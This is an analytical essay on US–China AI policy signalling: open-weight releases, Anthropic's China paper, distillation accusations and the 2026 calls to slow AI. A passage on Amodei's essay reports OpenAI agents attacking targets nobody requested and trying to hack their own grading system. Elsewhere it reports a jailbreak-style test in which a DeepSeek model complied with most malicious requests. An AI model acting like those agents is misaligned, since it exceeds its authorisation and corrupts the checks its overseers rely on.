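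The White House published its AI Action Plan in July. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the passage on open models, which calls for "leading open models founded on American values" and gives them "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The passage leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer", while the government creates a supportive environment. Its recommended actions were modest:

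- make it easier for startups and academics to buy computing power without long contracts
- give researchers more access to private computing, models and data
- publish a new research and development plan
- encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models

None of these measures paid companies to release models or penalised those that refused. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support for open-sourcing as unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

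OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models for free. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one came close to o4-mini, one of its smaller commercial models, on core reasoning tests and could run on a single chip. OpenAI had also trained a version for misuse in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and found that it still fell short of what the company's safety rules classed as high capability. OpenAI kept its best models closed, including GPT-5, which it launched two days later.

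OpenAI published two posts on the day it released gpt-oss. *Introducing gpt-oss*, written for developers, was mostly about performance, cost and hardware, with one sentence near the end about expanding "democratic AI rails". *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), from OpenAI's global affairs team, presented the same models as an incentive for "swing states" to build on democratic AI instead of autocratic AI. It also said that OpenAI had designed them "to align with US policy priorities". Fortune (2025) reported that Altman looked forward to the world using "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values".

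Outsiders also connected the release to Washington. Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) quotes Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, calling the release "critically important" and pointing to the Action Plan. The plan remained the clearest official statement on open models, and in it officials had said they had no power over the choice OpenAI had just made.

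### When agreement is evidence of coordination

Suppose an observer thinks OpenAI is equally likely to follow the government on openness or to decide for itself. If it follows the government, it is certain to release an open-weight model after the plan. If it decides for itself, it releases one anyway with probability *r*. After a release, the chance that OpenAI was following the government is 1/(1 + *r*), which is 91% if *r* is 0.1 and 59% if *r* is 0.7. A company doing what the government wants is therefore good evidence of coordination only if the company would probably have done something else on its own.

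Three explanations, each with different predictions, are worth testing: the government steered the companies, the companies sought the government's favour, or both reacted to Chinese competition.

| Explanation | Timing | Money | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government steering | Companies commit after officials decide | Contracts or computing power depend on releasing weights | Companies close to the government open up together |
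| Seeking favour | Official language appears once officials' wishes are known | Companies hope for contracts or lighter rules | Those with most to gain from Washington echo it most |
| Chinese competition | Companies and officials both move after R1, in either order | Free models help to sell something else | Each company opens whatever suits its business |

The timing weakens the case that the government steered OpenAI toward open weights. Altman had called for a new strategy almost six months before the plan, and OpenAI had promised an open model almost four months before it. On 11 July Altman postponed a launch scheduled for the following week, saying the model needed more safety tests. Without that delay, gpt-oss would have come out before the plan.

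Altman had stood beside Trump at the Stargate announcement ten days before his Reddit answer, so officials could have made a private request much earlier. But an executive carrying out a president's request would probably not call it a low priority that his colleagues disputed. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to change course. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) in the spring that business customers wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and that OpenAI's shrinking lead made a fully closed approach hard to justify. This puts *r* much closer to 0.7 than to 0.1.

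The wish to win favour explains the language of the release better than the decision to make it. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models* reports that OpenAI hoped to "curry favor" with both developers and the Trump administration. The two posts fit this, because the policy language is concentrated in the one meant for governments. But OpenAI had offered officials the phrase about American rails in March, so it was not simply copying the White House. Some of the agreement between the company and the plan may come from the company's own lobbying.

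There is little sign that government funding depended on releasing open-weight models. In its 2025 awards, the Pentagon offered OpenAI no more than it offered Anthropic, which had no open-weight model.

Meta is the best evidence against government steering. It had dominated open-weight AI with its Llama models, so a government organising an American open-weight campaign would have started with Meta. Instead, a week after the Action Plan, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta then kept the first models in its next family, Muse, closed. Meta had many reasons to stay on good terms with Trump, so its retreat from openness also counts against the idea that companies chose openness mainly to please the president.

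Meta's behaviour also fits poorly with the third explanation, competition. Llama had fallen behind its competitors, and a company that is behind usually has more to gain from giving models away. Competition could still explain Meta's behaviour if each company responds to it differently, but allowing for this makes the explanation hard to disprove. Evidence of steering would be stronger if a company published its best model after officials had asked it to, even though it would clearly lose sales, but OpenAI did nothing like that in 2025.

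### The American releases of 2026

Competition from China grew in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the United States was "tying itself in knots" over data centres and the approval of new models, and that this was how to lose the AI race.

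Sacks, an influential adviser, had favoured light regulation for years, and Kimi K3 gave him a new argument for it. His alarm is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing intended with the model, if it intended anything, and better evidence of what he wanted from Washington.

A week later, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, asked American policymakers to support open weights and avoid premature restrictions. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, accurately presents their statement as companies petitioning their government. The signatories conceded that nobody can recall weights once they are published, but argued that people defending against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They also asked officials to distinguish theft from ordinary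 distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

On 4 August, eleven days after the statement, the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary testing of new models. The plan left out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The companies may have won this exemption, or officials may already have settled on it. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, adds that the tests were for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models might face review later if they made a breakthrough. This suggests that officials exempted open models at least partly because they were weaker. A White House determined to spread American open models regardless of the risks would have had no reason to keep the option of reviewing them later.

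Other signs of official enthusiasm were mixed. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the 24-page national security technology strategy that the White House published in August. The omission may mean little, because the strategy's lists were not meant to be complete and a separate White House AI plan was still due. A request from Congress is more informative. On 20 November two senior House Republicans, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, urged Trump to give companies that build open-weight models access to federal computing power and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, its supporters in Congress were still asking for the kind of help that a government steering the turn to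 open weights would have offered at the start.

Companies released open models anyway. The scores below come from Amazon's own tests on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on the same benchmark.

| Model | Weights released | Main pitch | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October | The most capable American open model, and able to run at home on two desktop computers | 56.6 |
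| Beam (Reflection AI) | 16 October | Finishes a task with less text to process, and so at lower cost | 42.0 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December | Control for customers, speed and low cost | 74.2 |

Meta's return to open weights was partial. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a licence with "limited commercial terms", which is less generous than OpenAI's 2025 licence. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. OpenAI had likewise released gpt-oss but kept GPT-5 closed, as one would expect of companies that give models away for business reasons.

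Of the three companies, Reflection AI, a New York startup, has the closest ties to the government. It already had deals with several federal agencies when it announced Beam (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam's potential market as Western companies and governments that will not or cannot use Chinese models. Official suspicion of China therefore creates demand for Beam, and federal agencies may be among the buyers. This demand encourages the company, but it would have a reason to build such a model for private customers even if no official had asked for it.

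Amazon's motive was similarly plain, since a popular free model brings in business for its cloud and chips. In its announcement of Ergo, Amazon (2026) wrote that customers had asked for control over their AI, and compared the model's speed and cost with Kimi K3.1 Pro's. On Amazon's private coding tasks, Ergo averaged $1.41 a task and Kimi $1.58. Customers can download Ergo for free or rent it through Amazon's cloud, and a much faster version runs on Amazon's Trainium chips (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

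Amazon boasted that Ergo ranked first among American open models on the seven coding benchmarks it reported. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) went further and placed the launch in a heated "US tech race with China". A Chinese analyst who relied on such coverage would see much more national purpose in Ergo than Amazon expressed in its sales pitch.

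### How Beijing adopted openness

Chinese companies had their own business reasons to publish weights, most of them unrelated to diplomacy. In his 2024 interview with 36Kr, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said that closed models give only temporary protection from competitors and that openness helps attract talented people. Open weights also suit a company short of chips, because users supply their own computing power, and they reassure foreign customers who would never send their data to a server in China. The approach worked. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen as a foundation for research and industry in many countries.

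The Chinese government made openness part of its diplomacy only after that success. In July 2025, six months after R1 and three days after the American plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. At the same event, China published a plan for global AI governance that promoted open-source cooperation across borders. Within the same week, both governments had thus adopted a policy that some of their companies were already pursuing. That November, Xi Jinping pressed for the proposed organisation at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

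Garbarino and Moolenaar warned that Beijing was deliberately using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. Beijing may well want that now, but open weights are a poor tool for it, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever China does. Washington, by contrast, could cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips overnight. American companies were choosing Chinese models mainly because the models were cheaper and nearly as good. Users could still become somewhat dependent if they come to rely on new versions, or if Chinese models set the standards that other software follows.

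Not all Chinese companies have stayed open. Alibaba gave away many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it appeared in September 2025, for its own paid services. By July 2026 Chinese officials had also met leading technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). About a week after that report, Moonshot announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights. Either officials did not object to that release or they had not yet decided to stop such releases.

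The draft export controls of 16 October 2026 made Beijing's position much clearer. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, they cover 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would put other open-source exports through a simplified licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

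The government itself chose to make the exemption, which suggests that Beijing values the foreign popularity of its open models enough to protect it while tightening other controls. The exemption also gave up little in some respects, since no export rule can recover weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

The licensing process matters more for future models. If the final rules require a licence before a company can publish a powerful new model's weights, Beijing will be able to stop each release. If Beijing is willing to use that power, American officials could learn more about its intentions from the next Kimi than from R1. Chinese officials would still learn very little about Washington's intentions from the next Ergo.

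## Anthropic's China paper during the May 2026 Beijing summit

On 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to widen America's lead over China in AI. During the visit, the two governments also agreed to resume official AI talks, which had stalled after one meeting in Geneva in 2024. Chinese readers had to decide whether the paper showed Washington's real intentions, showed only Anthropic's, or could be ignored. The two main published responses described it as an attempt to influence the American government, which it probably was.

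### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) starts from the claim that computing power is the most important ingredient of advanced AI and that China has far too little of it. One analysis it cites puts Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's. Anthropic says American models are at least several months ahead, and that talented Chinese companies have been able to stay that close mainly by smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres, and by using fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

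Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. If Washington cut off Chinese labs' access to advanced American chips and stopped them from distilling American models, American models would be 12 to 24 months ahead. If it did not, Chinese models would be almost as good, and Beijing could make up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. Anthropic therefore recommended tighter chip controls with more money for enforcement, penalties for distillation, and official promotion of American AI abroad.

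Anthropic argued for a lead partly because it feared that AI would free authoritarian governments from needing people to carry out surveillance and enforce their orders, a need that has always limited repression. It also argued that a close contest would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing. As evidence of weaker safety practice in China, it reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

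Anthropic supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thought the talks would go best if the United States had a large lead. It also objected to the word "race" because the competition has no finish line. The paper is still race rhetoric in the ordinary sense, since its main claim is that democracies must stay ahead of China.

Anthropic attributed Chinese companies' work to their government, much as foreign readers might attribute its own paper to Washington. It described Chinese laboratories as under the Communist Party's "jurisdiction and control", and assumed that if one of them had built a model like Mythos, the party would have had first access to it. The party clearly has jurisdiction over these laboratories, but DeepSeek's history shows that its control over them varies a great deal.

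### How far the paper departed from Trump's diplomacy

The clearest disagreement was over chips. The administration had licensed H200 sales to China, while Anthropic wanted China to have less American computing power.

Anthropic and the administration were much closer on the question of talks. According to Fudan University, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said around the time of the summit that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance. Anthropic's argument about safety dialogue is nearly the same. A Chinese official who compared the two statements could reasonably have suspected coordination.

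The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the timing no coincidence. It also noted that Congress was debating export controls, chip licences and access to cloud computing, so the date also suited lobbying at home. Either way, the timing suggests that Anthropic wanted to influence American policy, but it is not evidence that an official asked for the paper.

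Publication during the summit is, if anything, evidence that Anthropic is independent of Washington. Suppose an observer considers two estimates equally likely: a 10% chance that Washington decides what Anthropic publishes, and a 70% chance. Suppose also that Washington would have stopped a paper that could spoil the visit. The paper then had a 90% chance of appearing under the first estimate and a 30% chance under the second, so its publication makes the first three times as likely as the second. This reasoning fails if the White House welcomed outside pressure that made its own terms look generous. But such an arrangement requires some trust, and Trump had barred Anthropic from federal contracts in February during its dispute with the Pentagon.

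### Chinese readings of Anthropic

Chinese commentators had been interpreting Anthropic's announcements since at least September 2025, when it barred companies under Chinese control from using Claude. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* collects reactions to Anthropic's distillation charges of February 2026, and its *Claude Mythos* collects reactions to the Mythos model in April. Two Chinese institutions then each published one piece on the distillation charges and another on the May paper. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily ran *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) and *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). An AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), then an article on the summit.

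| Reader, 2026 | Subject | Did the reader separate Anthropic from Washington? |
|---|---|---|
| 36Kr, a technology site, February | Distillation | Yes, Anthropic was using fear of China to win its dispute with the Pentagon |
| Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the news site Guancha, February | Distillation | Yes, Anthropic distrusts powerful AI without constraints in anyone's hands |
| Founder Park, a site for entrepreneurs, April | Mythos | Yes, Anthropic could sell protection from hackers |
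| Science and Technology Daily, 18 May | Distillation | No, Washington was running a campaign |
| Fudan University, 20 May | Distillation | No, government and industry were acting together |
| Fudan University, 25 May | The May paper | Yes, it was part of the domestic pressure for tighter controls |
| Science and Technology Daily, 10 June | The May paper | Yes, a company was urging its government to suppress competitors |

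36Kr based its reading partly on timing, since Anthropic published its accusations on the day the defence secretary summoned the company's leaders. But OpenAI had made a similar complaint to Congress eleven days earlier, so the subject was already under discussion. The Xinzhi column explains more of Anthropic's behaviour, because the company was accusing Chinese laboratories and refusing demands from the American military in the same week.

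Reactions to Mythos were less hostile than one might expect, given that some Chinese users call Anthropic's product "anti-China AI". ChinaTalk found slightly grudging respect. Anthropic had given selected Western companies early access to Mythos to find flaws in their software. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese companies, which relied on much of the same software, would have to find and fix the flaws themselves. China would be worse off whether or not Washington had any part in choosing the Western companies.

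Science and Technology Daily called the May paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and attributed three commercial motives to Anthropic: belittling Chinese rivals, getting Washington to restrict them, and winning official help with sales abroad. It noted that Anthropic's models reportedly cost dozens of times more to use than DeepSeek's. The motives are plausible, since each of Anthropic's recommendations would help its business. But commercial motives alone don't easily explain the ban on Chinese-controlled customers, which cost Anthropic sales.

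In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) writes that political analysts in Beijing often look for a coordinated plot against China and miss both the sincere beliefs and the infighting behind American policy. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang explained to a Chinese attendee that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to lead because he prefers democracy and expects AI to be extremely powerful. The attendee, who had worked around AI for years, found this almost too simple to believe.

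Fudan University's reading of the paper was the soundest because it didn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Fudan listed the paper alongside a White House memorandum on distillation and a House bill on chipmaking equipment as pressure for tighter controls. The White House wrote the memorandum, so it is an odd example of pressure on Washington, but the list shows that the government faced pressure from several sources.

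### What published commentary can show

Published Chinese commentary does not show what China's leaders privately believe. Both Science and Technology Daily pieces appeared in English, so they were written at least partly for foreign readers. Anthropic suggested that Chinese officials and state media try to influence American policymakers by calling export controls futile, while executives at Chinese AI companies say the chip shortage holds them back.

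Private views of Mythos seem to have differed from the public ones. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials feared Mythos as a potential cyber weapon and resented being denied even ordinary use of it. But anonymous accounts may also be meant to influence an audience, and this one appeared while both governments were preparing for Xi's September visit to Washington.

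Censorship also shapes what people write. In September a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, broke off a passage about communism on his personal blog, saying he was worried about the censors. Published commentary is therefore better evidence of which arguments the authorities allow, and which ones writers expect to persuade, than of what the writers privately think. Formal statements are slightly stronger evidence, because a ministry that threatens countermeasures loses credibility if it never takes any.

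### How the distillation charge became government policy

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1. On 12 February 2026 it told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work and was using new methods to avoid detection, according to Taipei Times (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February with much more detail. It accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for about 150,000 (less than 1%). Anthropic said it had used technical records to trace the accounts, in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new Claude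 model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described it as the first major American response to the companies' complaints. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop defences with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. A House committee had advanced a bill on 22 April to list and possibly sanction offenders, and on 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments.

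Anthropic wrote of "industrial-scale campaigns" in February, and NSTM-4 later used the same phrase. The government said in the memorandum that it had its own information, so the shared phrase does not prove that both relied on the same evidence. But Just Security points out that the public debate had so far relied on disclosures by companies that considered themselves victims. In May, Anthropic cited the memorandum as a sign that policymakers were addressing the threat. An observer who treats Anthropic's report, NSTM-4 and the May paper as three independent confirmations may be counting the same evidence three times.

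The figures also measure only how much Chinese companies took, not how much it helped them. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory. Fudan University argues that copying outputs cannot transfer the more efficient model designs DeepSeek is known for. Even if both points are right, distillation may still have saved Chinese companies a good deal of time and money.

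China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the White House's allegations groundless. After American officials threatened sanctions in July over Moonshot's Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce defended distillation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), complaining of a double standard because American companies distilled Chinese models too. Fudan University gives the example of Cursor, an American coding tool whose makers built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The comparison is weak because Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, while Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude.

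The Commerce Ministry also cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Chinese officials could therefore distinguish American companies from the US government when the companies supported Beijing's case.

The American position hardened in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and the American models each had targeted (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

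It would have been a mistake to attribute the distillation charge to the American government in February, but it was correct after NSTM-4, because the White House had by then adopted the charge as its own. A state can become responsible for private conduct in much the same way. Fudan University went further and described Washington as using distillation to bring its own institutions into line. The order of events fits successful lobbying better than Fudan's account, since OpenAI had been complaining for about a year before the White House acted.

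### Race rhetoric as lobbying

American companies have invoked China in Washington for years, often in support of incompatible policies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the habit to at least 2017, when Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a 2024 campaign that used the same argument against a California bill requiring safety tests. Anthropic invokes China to justify tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

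The same threat can be used to argue for either more chip exports or fewer, so a company's warning about China is weak evidence of what Washington intends. It mostly shows what the company wants and which argument it thinks will work. Transformer acknowledges that some people who make the argument sincerely believe it. It also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which would be more of a concern if the article had not criticized the company.

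Transformer also doubts the premise and gives further evidence that Beijing is not aiming for AGI. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state AGI project would need. But Chinese leaders could want to lead in other kinds of AI, so this evidence counts only against a race to AGI.

Race rhetoric can also change the governments it describes. In 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the opening line of the White House's new AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports a related view among some Chinese commentators, that American companies strengthen the state's claim to control AI when they call it vital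 to national security. If they are right, Anthropic's warnings could eventually lead to more state control over the company, which would make its actions a better guide to Washington's wishes than they were in May.

### Jeffrey Ding's objections

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares Anthropic's paper to religious dogma and disputes seven of its assumptions, the most important of which concern timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and the new paper put transformative AI in 2028. Anthropic also claimed that a military could field a new AI capability within weeks. Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies found much slower change. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armed forces.

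Chip controls may slow China now, but they also encourage it to build an independent chip industry. If AI takes ten years or more to alter national power, China has time to build that industry before the contest is decided, and the controls look much less attractive.

Ding also questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer and argues that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. Ding grants that Chinese rules on software flaws might have required a company to share the discoveries of a model like Mythos with the state, but notes that it is unclear whom the rules cover.

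A reader replied beneath the essay that Ding had not taken seriously the chance that AI would improve massively in a surprisingly short time, including by improving itself. This is a good answer on capabilities, since Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, who specialises in the low-level code that makes models run fast, expected in September that AI would probably match him within six months to a year. But the reader's reply is a weaker answer on Ding's main subject, which was how quickly armies and companies can reorganise to use AI.

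### Are such papers noise?

Anthropic's paper gave Chinese analysts a useful warning, although a foreign ministry might reasonably ignore papers like it because they bind nobody and companies with products to sell publish them constantly. Anthropic complained that Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and six months later the Commerce Department restricted such rentals. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing.

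This does not show that Anthropic caused the rule or knew about it in advance. Nvidia was lobbying for looser controls over the same period, so an analyst who treated every company's paper as a forecast would have predicted both tighter and looser controls. The analyst could have made a better forecast by checking which requests already had official support. By 14 May the White House had adopted the complaint about distillation, and a House committee had unanimously backed a bill to punish the practice. The request to close off overseas data centres had less visible backing, so Beijing had more reason to be surprised when Washington granted it.

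## The September 2026 calls to slow AI development

In May, Anthropic asked the US government to widen America's lead over China. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar request but also asked American companies to slow down, and the heads of two competitors agreed with him within hours. The US government rejected the idea, so the companies were calling for more restraint than their government was. Chinese observers had to decide whether the proposal was sincere, a commercial tactic or part of an American plan against them.

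### What Amodei proposed

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI company staff had already signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had discussed the need for such a framework with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

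A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

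Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
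- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he did not ask them to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and he wanted to gain this time without giving up America's lead.

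His proposals on China followed from that last condition. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling, distillation and the renting of computing power in foreign data centres. He wrote that these measures could "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. But he accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. In a CBS interview the next day, he called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma". He also told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

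Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied to the essay, "Dario is right." This was a weak signal because it committed xAI to nothing. Altman went further and promised that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators, a promise outsiders could later check. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that by 17 September neither man had defended the idea against Trump's attacks.

### How Washington replied

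Trump first replied on 13 or 14 September (news agencies differ on the date). He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Grech reports that on 14 September Trump called the premise behind the slowdown a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

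The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium and had just argued that self-regulation was not enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a more moderate position, saying that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that America had to stay ahead of China.

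The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that other members of Congress wanted new rules for AI. It also reports, citing unnamed sources, that American and Chinese officials planned to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September. So by 14 September there was public evidence that Washington's diplomacy differed from the president's comments.

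### How Beijing replied

Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, answered a question about the essay on 14 September. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest, and called on all parties to promote the open and inclusive development of AI. Guo criticised Amodei's approach without accusing the American government of anything, which made sense for a ministry preparing for Xi's visit ten days later.

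The state-run newspaper Global Times was much harsher. In an editorial, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and claimed its real purpose was to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. The editorial thus attributed the essay to Washington, even though the president was rejecting its main proposal.

Stan (2026) reported an equally harsh official response in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan quoted China's commerce ministry calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan concluded that the ministry had treated a personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

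The attribution to the ministry is doubtful. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) mentions the commerce ministry only in connection with distillation, the subject of an American security advisory a few days earlier. The ministry did accuse the United States of pursuing an AI monopoly on that subject. Stan took the quotation from Global Times, which relied heavily on interviews with researchers in its coverage of the essay. The words may therefore have come from a researcher or from the ministry's complaint about distillation. In either case, a Western journalist would have misread China much as the ministry had supposedly misread the United States, so Guo's statement is a safer guide to the official Chinese position.

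The researchers interviewed by Global Times were more careful than its editorial. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a copy of the newspaper's report, quotes three of them:

- Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance. On this view, Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company.
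- Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns a company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation. Liu thought that such talk also served American geopolitical competition, but that people should take AI's long-term risks seriously.
- Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow its AI. Xiang said that Amodei's position reflected the views of some Americans, including certain officials.

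Xiao's explanation doesn't depend on coordination between Anthropic and the government, and Xiang's wording allows for officials who disagree. Both describe what was happening in Washington more accurately than the editorial did.

### How far the charge of containment was justified

People who called the essay an attempt to contain China could quote Amodei, who had said he wanted to slow China's progress. Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in the essay, which is not many for about 3,900 words, but what he asked Washington to do matters more than the count.

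A calculation shows how a slowdown at home and restrictions on China would together affect the American lead. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead, measured at today's pace of progress. If they then work at a fraction *u* of that pace and Chinese companies at a fraction *c*, the American lead after *T* months is L + (u − c)T. The table's figures are illustrative and assume an initial lead of six months.

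| American pace | Chinese pace | American lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | None |
| 75% | 75% | 6 months |
| 75% | 50% | 12 months |
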